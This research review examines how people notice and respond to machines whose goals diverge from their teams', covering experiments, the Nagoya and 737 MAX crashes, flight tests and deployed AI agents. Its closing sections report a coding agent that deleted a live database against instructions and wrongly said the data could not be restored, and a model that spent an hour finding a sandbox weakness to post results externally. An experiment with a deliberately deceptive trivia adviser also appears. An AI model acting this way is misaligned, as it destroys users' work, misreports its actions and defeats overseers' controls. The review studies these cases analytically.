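This study was exploratory, and Agbeyibor and colleagues say that its design limited comparisons between the versions. They also did not measure trust comprehensively. Participants' preferences are informative about acceptance, but participants could like a pilot that is unsafe.

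### Help that people stop checking

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, examined the performance of the basic and threat-avoiding pilots with 28 participants. The second pilot used control barrier functions, a technique for keeping a machine out of forbidden states. Suppose h is the aircraft's distance from the edge of a ship's weapon range. The software may use only those controls that satisfy

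rate of change of h ≥ -α(h)

where α(h) falls to zero at the edge. If α(h) were 0.01h per second, an aircraft 10 km from the edge could approach it at up to 100 metres per second. At 1 km the limit would be 10 metres per second, and at the edge the aircraft could get no closer. Among the permitted controls, the software picks the one nearest to what it would otherwise have done, so it departs from the planned route no more than it has to.

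When the workload was heavy, this pilot greatly reduced damage to the aircraft and made results more consistent across participants, though missions took longer. However, where several weapon ranges overlapped, the software sometimes found no control that satisfied every limit. It then flew into range without warning. Some participants did not reroute the aircraft in time, and those who experienced such a failure said they trusted the software less.

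Agbeyibor and colleagues also tested situation awareness, or how well participants understood what was going on around them. Under the heavy workload, 70% answered correctly with the basic pilot and 44% with the threat-avoiding one. This gap may overstate the loss of awareness, because the example questions they give differ for the two pilots. One is about how many enemy ships appeared, and the other is about which quarter of the search area was emptiest.

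Eye trackers showed that participants looked at the control screen just as much with either pilot. If their awareness dropped, the eye-tracking data did not show it. This is a problem for using gaze to measure vigilance, since a person can watch a screen without considering what the machine is trying to do.

In interviews, two participants described the pilot's movements as deliberate steps towards its own goals, or as attempts to suggest something to them. The software had no goals of its own and could not make suggestions. Both participants were unfamiliar with AI and had expected a highly intelligent agent. Two people are too few to show how common this mistake is, but they do show that people can see a divergent goal where none exists. Experiments on detecting divergence therefore also need to count false alarms. The hijacking experiment could not do this because it included only one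 hijacking and no innocent detour.

### People who stop helping

A machine's failure can also change how its partner behaves towards it. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play a computer game in which a person and a robot carried boxes to a drop-off point for a shared score. Either could carry a light box alone, but a heavy box needed both. A medium box could be carried by one or both, though one carrier moved thirty times more slowly than two. Everyone played twice, and for half of the participants the robot performed badly in the second game, breaking eight boxes, delivering four to the wrong place and fetching three out of order.

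| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the robot (1 to 5), robot reliable throughout** | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| **Trust in the robot (1 to 5), robot fails in second game** | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| **Seconds to answer its calls for help, robot reliable throughout** | 12 | 7 |
| **Seconds to answer its calls for help, robot fails in second game** | 15 | 30 |

Participants whose robot failed took twice as long to answer its calls for help, while the others got faster with practice. Those whose robot failed also rated themselves as less trustworthy partners. They asked the robot for help less often and carried more boxes alone, but these two changes were not statistically significant. Hardly any participants broke boxes on purpose, although doing so would have let them skip a heavy box and keep the bonus for delivering in order.

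The slower responses may reflect strategy rather than ill will. If a robot keeps dropping things, a player who wants a high score should deliver the light boxes first and leave the robot waiting. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they measured could be efficiency. Response times also varied enormously among participants whose robot failed, so a few very slow people may have raised the average considerably.

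Whatever the motive, the robot gets less help just when it is doing badly, so the team's results may suffer from both the robot's poor performance and the lost help. A robot that learns its partner's preferences from her behaviour could also misread the delay and infer that she cares less about heavy boxes than she does. The robot in this game had a fault but no separate goal. If people believed that a robot was working for someone else, they might withdraw their help more sharply, and with better reason.

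### Whether distrust spreads

People who work with several machines at once could come to distrust all of them because one went wrong, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues looked for this effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots monitored the drones for errors and picked one to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

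The bad drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it added to their workload. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication. With 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The pilots' expertise may also help explain why the result differs from earlier laboratory studies, which found this pull-down effect on trust.

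Judging each drone separately makes sense when one has a damaged sensor, because the other drones' sensors may be fine, but it is a mistake when the problem is the objective and all four drones run the same software. If one drone then gives up the mission to save fuel, that is good evidence about the other three, even if they have flown perfectly so far. In this case, the pilots' ability to judge each drone separately would lead them to trust the other three too much. The experiment could not show this because its drones differed only in reliability.

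Distrust might also spread from machines to people. In the Arizona State experiment, members of low-performing teams trusted each other less than members of high-performing teams and were more inclined to want a way to monitor their human teammate. Distrust of the agent may have spread to the teammate, or poor performance may simply have caused friction. Schelble and colleagues' experiment did vary the AI's conduct by design. That conduct was mostly unrelated to trust in the human teammate, though it affected how fearful and sceptical participants were of that person. If distrust does spread to people, it would be harmful because the other person is often the only one who can confirm that the machine is misbehaving.

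### How few missions change the agent's goal

Missions can reveal failures that no questionnaire would pick up. Navigators were instructed to report a pilot heading for enemy territory, and if asked beforehand, most would presumably have said they would. But most teams failed to do so while they were also busy with photographs. Repeated missions also show changes over time that a single rating would miss, such as teams getting worse at handling agent failures.

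Yet most of these experiments varied something other than the machine's goal. The box-carrying robot and the unreliable drone performed poorly, the Georgia Tech pilots differed in authority, and Schelble and colleagues' AI differed in its ethics. Only the hijacked aircraft had a pilot that clearly worked against its team, for at most 20 minutes of nearly seven hours of flying.

The divergence was also unusually abrupt. Before the hijacking, the pilot's mistakes followed the experimenters' schedule and had nothing to do with the enemy site, so even a very attentive navigator could not have predicted the hijacking. A pilot with a hidden fuel penalty would instead show a pattern that its teammates could try to work out over several missions. An experiment could compare this pilot with one that had a faulty altitude sensor and lost the team the same number of points, and record whether the photographer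 asked for a repair or began to question what the pilot was trying to do.

The participants would also need something to lose. Those in the Arizona State experiment earned $10 an hour whether or not the pilot delivered their aircraft to the enemy.

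## Experiments in which the machine's goal really differs

The hijacked pilot flew towards the enemy site because the experimenters' script required it. In a smaller group of experiments, a program calculates which action scores highest on its own objective, which differs from its partner's. The goals then really differ, whether or not anybody notices, and researchers can measure the difference because they know which action scores highest on each objective at every step. They can therefore identify the conflicts and see how people respond.

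### An adviser that cares less about safety

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a mild divergence, in which a person and a machine share two aims but weigh them differently. The person plays a soldier searching a town for gunmen, one building at a time. At each building, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside, and a software adviser recommends either going straight in or using an armoured robot, which protects the soldier but takes time to deploy. The person makes the final decision.

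The person and the adviser each score the outcome with the same formula:

reward = -w × (health cost) - (1 - w) × (time cost)

Here w is the weight on the soldier's health, which can differ between the person and the adviser. In the simulated mission, meeting a gunman without protection has a health cost of 10, and deploying the armoured robot has a time cost of 10. If the chance of a gunman is p, the expected cost is 10wp for going straight in and 10(1 - w) for using the robot. The table shows these costs for a cautious person with a w of 0.8 and an adviser with a w of 0.5.

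| Chance of a gunman | Person: go straight in | Person: use armoured robot | Adviser: go straight in | Adviser: use armoured robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| **50%** | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| **90%** | 7.2 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |

At a 10% risk, the person's and the adviser's objectives both favour going straight in. At the two higher risks, the person prefers to use the armoured robot, but the adviser's objective still favours going in. With equal weights on health and time, it always will, because the robot's delay is certain and the injury is only possible. As with the convoy's two roads, the objectives conflict over only some choices.

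Bhat and colleagues first ran the mission with simulated people, whose sensitivity to good and bad advice was based on participants in an earlier study. A simulated person's trust averages α / (α + β). After each building, α grows if the recommended action turned out at least as well for her as the alternative would have; otherwise, β grows. When the chance of a gunman at each building was 70%, trust ended up much lower if the two sets of weights were far apart, but at 30% a mismatch made little difference.

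The rule for updating trust explains much of this result. For a cautious person, advice to go straight in counts as a success whenever the building is empty. An adviser that always gave it would succeed at about 28 of 40 buildings in the safer town and 12 of 40 in the more dangerous one. If α and β both started at 5 and grew in steps of 1, trust would end at 0.66 in the safer town and 0.34 in the more dangerous one, although the adviser had the same objective in both. A person who judges advice by its results can therefore miss a difference in objectives while the results are good.

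The same rule can penalise an adviser whose objective is identical to the person's. In the simulation, trust was generally low when both were extremely cautious. The adviser chose what was best on average, but the person judged each choice by its outcome. Sending an armoured robot into a building that turned out to be empty looked like a waste of time.

### What students made of the adviser

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which 54 University of Michigan students played the soldier. Each student completed three missions of 40 buildings, with a different adviser each time. The non-learner assumed the student's weights matched its own. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and used them to predict what the student would do, but kept optimising for its own. The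 adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and adopted them.

The learners used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the weights that best explain the student's choices. Suppose an adviser assigns equal probability to a student's w being 0.8 or 0.5. It recommends going straight into a building with a 90% chance of a gunman, and she uses the armoured robot anyway. With the simulation's settings, the probability that her w is 0.8 rises to about 72%. If she follows the advice and her trust is 0.5, the probability falls only to about 38%, because she may have gone in just out of trust in the adviser.

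In the first experiment, with 30 students, the learning started from a good estimate of students' priorities based on earlier participants' data. In the second, with 24 students, it started with every weight equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate: average trust (0 to 1)** | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| **Recommendations followed, of 40** | 36 | 35 | 36 |
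| **Team score** | 61 | 60 | 56 |
| **No starting estimate: average trust (0 to 1)** | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| **Recommendations followed, of 40** | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| **Team score** | 46 | 49 | 52 |

When the starting estimate was good, there was little left to learn, and students trusted all three advisers about equally. The only significant difference was that students said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even the adaptive learner's small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable.

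When the machine had no good starting estimate, students trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than the other two and followed it more often. They trusted the non-adaptive learner hardly more than the non-learner, apparently because it learned what they cared about but did not act on it.

Team scores did not differ significantly in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues think that students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices whatever the adviser recommended. In the second experiment, however, students reported more frustration with the two advisers that kept their own weights, and thought they had performed worse with them.

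A real effect on scores is still possible, because scores varied a lot between students and the second experiment had only 24 students. The non-learner's teams averaged 61 points in the first experiment and 46 in the second, but badly chosen weights may not explain the difference. Different students took part in the two experiments, the score depended on how much each student said they valued health and time, and the adaptive learner's average also fell.

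It is also unclear what the students thought was wrong with the adviser. After each building, a screen showed them whether a gunman had been inside. If the adviser kept recommending the riskier option, a cautious student might conclude that it gave too much weight to time or that it was bad at assessing danger.

### A robot that misjudges its partner's appetite for risk

The students could overrule the search adviser, but a robot that acts for itself is harder to work around. In a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang paired people with a robot in joint-pursuit games that involved risk. The robot assumed that its partner was either risk-averse or risk-seeking, and the two-by-two design tested correct and incorrect assumptions with each kind of partner.

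Smith and Zhang modelled attitudes to risk with cumulative prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics in which people can weigh losses more heavily than gains. Suppose a shortcut has an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 25. It gains 3 points on average, so a player who cares only about the average will take it. A player who counts losses double values it at 8 - 10, or -2, and will avoid it.

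The researchers built this into the way the robot learns the value Q of each action:

Q ← Q + α(ρ(τ) - Q)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the estimate, and τ is the set of possible results and their probabilities. In this robot, ρ is the value that a person with a particular attitude to risk would put on those results, whereas in ordinary learning it would be an average.

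The researchers also needed to know each participant's attitude, so they tried to create it by leading some participants to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one. They excluded eight people who did not respond as intended and analysed results from 38, each of whom played seven games.

When the robot was wrong about its human partner's attitude to risk, the team earned significantly less reward and completed significantly fewer games successfully, both in simulations and with people. Games also took longer. Teams with a risk-averse human took more risks than they did when the robot was right, and teams with a risk-seeking human took fewer. Participants rated the mistaken robot as less trustworthy, and their ratings fell over time. The workshop paper does not give the sizes of these effects.

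This is a borderline case of goal divergence. The robot chooses as if it ranked the options differently from its partner, but only because it misjudges her attitude, so telling it her real attitude should solve the problem. The participants' attitudes also came from what the researchers told them about the penalties. The participants may have differed from the robot mainly in how much danger they expected, which would make the conflict partly a disagreement about facts.

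Adapting to a partner's attitude can still help when the robot judges that attitude correctly. In simulations by Smith and Zhang (2025, *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*), an agent that could adapt to a partner's unknown attitude coordinated better than one that assumed its partner was rational.

### Games with mixed motives

The search adviser could not gain anything by making the soldier worse off. In a mixed-motive game, players share some interests but can also profit from one another's cooperation, as with the two trucks that could wait or drive on at each mountain pass. Such games are a fairly new topic in research on machine teammates. *Agent teaming in mixed-motive situations* (Jayaraman, 2024) describes a symposium where groups discussed how consensus affects trust and what researchers should study next.

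*Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams* summarises a project that used an online game of this kind. Players could choose a selfish action, which earned them more but drained the team's shared resources, or a cooperative one, which earned them less but benefited the team. They could also exchange messages. Cooperation stayed stable in teams whose motives matched at the start, while trust and cooperation were more likely to fluctuate in teams whose motives did not.

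Messages reduced players' uncertainty about a teammate's motives or skill and helped steer teams towards cooperation. A promise to wait at a pass does not change either driver's payoffs there, but in a repeated game the other driver can see whether the promise was kept and respond at the next pass. With the payoffs from the earlier example, a driver who breaks her promise gains 1 point at that pass. If the other truck then no longer waits for her and she also keeps driving on, she loses 1 point at every later pass.

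Players generally considered cooperative teammates more trustworthy, but in teams that stayed misaligned, even cooperative players eventually got low ratings. If this also happens with machines, a cooperative machine could lose its partners' trust because of how another teammate plays. Players who did not cooperate often saw themselves as more skilled, which reinforced their selfish play.

The project summary omits the sample size, the effect sizes, and whether people or programs played the teammates, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about machines. It is also unclear whether matching motives caused the stable cooperation, because players who start out cooperating may just be more trusting.

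### When the human defects

In a mixed-motive game, the person may be the one who puts private gain first. According to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, people cooperate with AI agents significantly less than with humans if they know which one they are dealing with, though not in every culture. Researchers call this effect algorithm exploitation. In experiments that Karpus and colleagues published in 2021, participants expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human would but returned its cooperation less often, so distrust does not explain the effect well.

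Knowing that a partner is a machine can affect people's willingness to cooperate more than the machine's behavior does. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, found that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only while people did not know they were playing with a bot. They also report that the bias against bots persisted even as the bots continued to cooperate.

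People trust less when they know an AI is involved, according to research described in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026). More than 3,000 people played five types of two-player games for real money, to see how they behave when an algorithm makes choices that affect other people's earnings. Patten and Li's *Effects of Interoceptive Inference in Mixed-Motive Human-Robot Teams* suggests that symbols representing a robot's internal states may not be enough to reduce exploitation.

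A person who defects first can also misread the machine's reaction. Suppose the convoy leader drives on at the first pass because she expects the agent's truck to wait for her. If the agent's rule is to wait at first and then copy her previous move, it will drive on at the second pass. She may then conclude that the agent is pursuing only its own progress, even though it would have kept waiting if she had waited too.

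Machines playing the same game can also cooperate more or less depending on how they learned to play. *Understanding Human-AI Cooperation Through Game-Theory and Reinforcement Learning Models* compared three learning algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma and Hawk-Dove. In Hawk-Dove, each player gains by being aggressive if the other gives way, but both get their worst outcome if neither does. Two trucks arriving at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge are in this position. Cooperation was significantly higher in Hawk-Dove, perhaps because refusing to give way is so risky. It was also higher with the Deep Q-Network algorithm than with the other two. This effect of the algorithm makes it harder for a partner to infer a machine's payoffs from its behaviour.

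Outside the laboratory, people can often stop using a machine they dislike. McKee (2022), who trained agents for a mixed-motive game, argues for experiments in which participants can choose to stay with an agent or leave it. Their choice would show whether they find the agent useful enough to keep, which a trust rating alone does not.

### An adviser that works against its team

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, gave the machine an objective opposed to its team's. They had 75 university students, in teams of three, play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI adviser. In each round, the students chose a difficulty level and answered the question individually. They then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and distributed influence points among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer.

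The points are a behavioural measure of trust, because a team that misplaces them gets a lower score. Suppose a team gives 40% of its points to the AI and 20% to each of its three students. If the AI is wrong and two of the students are right, the team scores 40% of the maximum. If the students had ignored the AI and divided the points equally among themselves, they would have scored 67%.

For the first 10 rounds, the AI was 75% accurate and did nothing to harm the team. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score without the students' knowledge. The 13 teams that faced the more effective of two hostile versions scored significantly lower per round than they had before. Scores also fell for the 12 teams that faced the other version, but not by a statistically significant amount.

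Students gave fewer points to the AI's answers as the hostile rounds went on, and the decline was highly significant under the more effective version. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learned to distrust the AI, but only after it had done significant harm. The students did not learn to give more weight to their best player or less to their worst, so they got little better at deciding whom to believe instead of the AI.

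The experiment does not separate the effect of hostility from the effect of error. The researchers compared the hostile rounds with the same teams' first 10 rounds, and no team had an adviser that made more random mistakes in the later rounds. Such an adviser would also have lowered the score and lost influence. Changes in the students' concentration or in the difficulty they chose could also have affected the later rounds. One version of the adviser did significantly more damage than the other, which is better evidence that the way an adviser misleads people matters.

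No team of language models played the game live, although the paper's full title mentions "teams of LLMs". Musaffar and colleagues gave recorded games to four language models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked each to distribute the points. The models received a record of who had been right in earlier rounds, the answers in the current round and the students' chat, but not the trivia questions, whose answers they might already have known. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams, while GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did slightly worse.

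All four models scored significantly lower in the hostile rounds. The drop was largest for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two that reason step by step before they answer. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early error may grow as such a model reasons, but they attribute the larger drop mainly to these models' high scores in the honest rounds. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, access to the students' chat raised the score notably, while a longer record of past answers made little difference, so the chat evidently contained clues about who was right that the record did not.

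### Trust and performance compared

People could see the results of the machine's choices in all these experiments, but its effect on the team varied.

| Machine | What people could see | Trust | Team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search adviser with its own weights** | Whether each building contained a gunman | Lower than for the adaptive adviser | No significant difference |
| **Robot that misjudged its partner** | The robot's moves and the results of each game | Lower, and fell over seven games | Less reward, fewer successes |
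| **Teammates with mixed motives** | How others used the shared resources | Fluctuated, and eventually fell even for cooperative players | Less stable cooperation |
| **Hostile trivia adviser** | The correct answer after each round | Fell over 15 rounds | Lower scores, significantly so with one version |

Performance seems to depend on how well people can manage without the machine. In the search mission, the student saw the drone's report and made the final decision, so a student who distrusted the drone could protect the score by doing extra work. In the pursuit games, the robot's moves affected the result, and the human could not make them for it. The trivia players could ignore the AI, but before they committed their points, they often had only their own uncertain answers to check it against. This explanation comes from comparing different tasks, and no experiment has yet varied people's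 access to independent information while keeping the machine's objective the same.

The studies measured trust in different ways, so it is hard to tell how quickly people noticed a divergence. In the second search experiment, trust in the non-learner averaged 0.42 over the mission and ended at 0.33, so it was probably still falling after students had seen dozens of recommendations. The trivia teams also adjusted gradually. Both groups learned the truth almost immediately after every choice, whereas the convoy leader may never find out what would have happened on the other road.

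None of the three experiments, which used a search adviser, a pursuit robot and a trivia adviser, reports asking participants what they thought the machine was trying to achieve. Their beliefs about its goal would affect what they did next. A student who thought the search adviser was bad at judging danger might ask for better software, while one who thought it valued time too highly might ask for its weights to be changed.

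The tasks were also short and had little at stake. A search mission lasted at most 25 minutes, the pursuit robot's partners played seven games, and the trivia teams faced a hostile adviser for 15 rounds. Nobody was hurt if the soldier met a gunman. Participants were new to their machines, so they had no long record of good service to reassure them and little time to spot a pattern. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often have delayed feedback and ambiguous outcomes, which would make a hostile adviser harder to identify. A team with more to lose might check the machine more carefully, or it might be too busy to check.

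## Evidence from deployed systems: accidents, flight tests and AI agents at work

Airline crews have far more at stake than students in a trivia game, and flight recorders preserve much of what crews do when a machine works against them. Accident reports can therefore show that such conflicts occur outside the laboratory, how they unfold and what harm they cause. They are a poor guide to how often conflicts occur, because investigators rarely write long reports about crews that resolved the problem. They also don't allow controlled comparisons, because no one can repeat a flight with only one thing changed.

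It is hard to estimate how often conflicts between crews and automation are fatal, because crews may not report the ones they resolve. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), on the crash of an Airbus at Nagoya in 1994, describes three earlier incidents involving Airbus aircraft, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which the crew's use of the controls conflicted with the automatic flight system. One fatal crash in four known events is a rate of 25%. If other crews had quickly resolved another 36 conflicts and reported none of them, the true rate would be 2.5%.

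Engineers had decided in advance what the autopilot at Nagoya and the software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes would do and under what conditions. Neither system chose a goal, but the pilots still faced a machine whose actions opposed their own, and they had very little time to work out why.

### Nagoya: a climb during a landing

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300-600R by hand towards the runway at Nagoya. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which switches the automatic systems from landing to climbing away. The lever is just below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots operate it with the same movement that reduces thrust. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds after he triggered it.

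| Seconds after the lever | Crew | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | First officer triggers the lever by accident | Go-around mode comes on and thrust rises |
| **5 to 7** | Captain points this out and says "disengage it" | Levels off at about 1,040 feet |
| **13** | Someone switches on both autopilots while the first officer pushes the control wheel forward | Autopilots come on in go-around mode |
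| **13 to 31** | Captain tells the first officer to push down, then notes that go-around mode is on | Stabiliser moves almost to its nose-up limit |
| **44 to 46** | First officer turns the autopilots off and says he still cannot push the nose down | Stabiliser stays where it is |
| **52** | Captain, a second later, asks about land mode | Stall protection adds thrust, which lifts the nose |
| **58** | Captain takes over and pushes the wheel to its limit | Starts to climb |
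| **66** | Captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | Climbs steeply, then stalls |

Two parts of this aircraft's tail raise and lower its nose: the elevators, which the pilot moves with the control wheel, and the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that keeps the aircraft balanced, or "in trim". The elevators are hinged to the stabiliser. By pushing the wheel, the first officer overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and moved it the opposite way to keep the aircraft on its climb. For a while, their effects roughly cancelled out. By trying to lower the nose, the first officer caused the autopilot to move the stabiliser towards the position that later forced the nose up.

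The captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The cockpit display showed it, and he told the first officer so twice after his first warning about the lever. His remarks suggest that he did not know how the aircraft was carrying out the climb, or that pushing on the wheel would not stop it. The Commission considers that he may not have realised the autopilots were on, may have thought the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode, or may have believed that a pilot could overpower the autopilots, partly because of his experience on Boeing 747s.

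The first officer seems not to have known how to cancel the mode. Pressing the land mode button alone does not cancel it, because the pilot must first select other modes for both vertical and sideways control. The Commission infers that the crew used only the land mode button. The first officer also did not tell the captain that he could not change the mode or that the wheel was unusually hard to push.

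Nothing actively warned the crew about the stabiliser. In the original design, a sound played when the stabiliser moved, in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive sounding during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound whenever an autopilot was in command. The remaining indicators were on the centre pedestal, and the cockpit was dark. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people aboard.

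The Commission found no malfunction that contributed to the Nagoya accident, so the accident resembles goal divergence more than a fault. It is an odd case, though, because a crew member had set the unwanted goal himself and both pilots wanted to get rid of it.

The Commission had a voice recording but still had to guess at much of what the pilots believed. It could not determine who switched on the autopilots, and "disengage it" could have referred to go-around mode or the automatic throttle. It listed 12 factors that caused the accident as a chain or in combination, but a single crash cannot show how much each contributed.

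Airbus had already offered a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. China Airlines had put off installing it because Airbus classed it as "recommended". The Commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of its abnormal state. This conclusion is fairly secure because it follows from how the autopilot worked. It is less certain that better training would have led this crew to act differently.

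### The 737 MAX: two crews and a bad sensor

The software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigators KNKT, shows that the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was wrong by 21 degrees. As the aircraft left the runway at Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake, warning that the aircraft was close to a stall. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes. The crew reasonably treated this as an instrument problem, and the captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer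 took more than a minute to find it.

As he began to read, the flaps came up for the second time and MCAS started to push the nose down. The flight recorder logged 17 activations in just over four minutes. The captain or first officer countered each one by trimming the nose back up, and MCAS usually started again about five seconds after they stopped. The pattern was very regular, but neither Boeing's flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS, and a pilot who did not know about the system had little reason to look for a pattern. The captain sent for an engineer who was travelling on the flight to come to the cockpit and see what was happening. All 189 people on board died.

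A different crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the night before, with the same bad sensor. They stopped MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. They had no more information about MCAS than the next crew, so people can evidently stop a machine without knowing its objective, as long as they recognise which part is moving and have a switch to turn it off. After landing, they did not report the shaking column or their use of the switch.

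These two flights are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the accident record. They show that a crew could contain the fault, but not why only one crew identified the stabiliser as the problem. The Lion Air crew's attention was divided, because air traffic control gave five heading instructions in little more than two minutes while the first officer was reading the checklist.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing everyone on board. Africanews (2022) quoted Ethiopia's transport minister as saying that the left sensor failed immediately after take-off and that MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Regulators had warned airlines about this danger before the crash. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019, the pilots switched off the electric trim but could not move the stabiliser by hand. In the last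 half-minute, the electric trim was working again and the stabiliser moved nose-down once more.

Investigators disagree about how much the pilots' actions mattered. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its own comments after its Ethiopian counterpart left them out of the final report. The NTSB (2023) said these comments described insufficient attention to human performance. In separate safety recommendations, it addressed the assumptions used in certifying the aircraft about how pilots would recognize and respond to a problem. If those assumptions were too optimistic, asking whether a better crew might have coped is of limited use.

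Unlike the Nagoya autopilot's goal, MCAS's goal did not conflict with the crew's. Neither the pilots nor the designers wanted a stall, and with a correct sensor reading, the software would not have pushed the nose down. But in each accident, the pilots used the controls against a stabiliser that was moving the other way, and they could not tell from its movement whether the cause was a bad sensor reading or an unwanted setting.

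Boeing redesigned MCAS without changing its purpose. According to Boeing, the system turns on only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a wrong reading. Pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### An aircraft that its crew could take over

Accidents overrepresent failure, so it helps to study a machine that mostly worked. From 2021 to 2023, the Canadian company Ribbit tested an autonomous flight system on a two-seat aeroplane that could fly with or without a pilot on board. The tests produced about 200 hours of data on taxiing, take-off, cruising and landing. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the tests to see how the crew's trust changed during a flight.

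Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from tests they had worked on. They estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. If the required level rose above their trust, a person would take over.

During taxiing, the required level was low because the aircraft was slow and little could go wrong. The pilot still took over sometimes because the system accelerated and braked more gently than he wanted, though the engineers were satisfied that it was working as designed. The software prioritised smoothness, while the pilot wanted to get on with the test. He could easily recognise this mild difference in priorities and resolve it by taxiing the aircraft himself.

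During take-off, the required level of trust rose with speed, vibration and workload, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the system. When the nose dropped suddenly after lift-off, his stress rose and his trust fell, even if the movement was objectively safe. His trust gradually increased during cruise because the system consistently flew more precisely and comfortably than he did. The required level of trust rose fastest and peaked during landing, then dropped once the aircraft was off the runway.

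Much of this variation came from changes in what the crew demanded of the system rather than in their opinion of it. Similarly, the convoy leader's threshold for using the agent rises with the harm it could do. A researcher who recorded only when the pilots took over could mistake higher stakes for a loss of trust.

The pilots did not always act on what they knew about the system's abilities. In some tests, the aircraft had to oscillate so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the software did, although they knew that the software had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the physical stress of the motion and the pilots' sense of control explain this difference.

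The trust curves are weak evidence. Five people drew them from memory and recordings, and they also consulted the times when they had switched the system off, so it is hardly surprising that the curves cross where a person took over. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, which also withheld some technical details. The paper covers normal flights, so it cannot show what would have happened to trust if the system had seriously worked against its crew.

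### A deleted database

AI agents that write and run software have more discretion than an autopilot, because they receive a task in ordinary language and choose the steps. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his public account, he had told it not to make further changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

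When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked. That is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its conduct whether or not the account is accurate. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, misjudged what its command would do, or given more weight to finishing the task than to the instruction, and the deletion would look the same in each case. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which would help whatever the cause.

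### A model withdrawn and brought back

A year later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gave a more detailed account of an agent that acted against instructions. The agent was a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Employees were using it internally, under monitoring, when it began to do things that the company's earlier tests had not revealed.

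In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI instructed it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox, software that confines a program, should have blocked its access to the outside. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and found one.

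This agent had two conflicting sets of instructions and followed the wrong one. A human employee could make the same mistake by misjudging which had priority. Working around the sandbox for an hour is harder to excuse, because the sandbox was a sign that the company did not want the upload.

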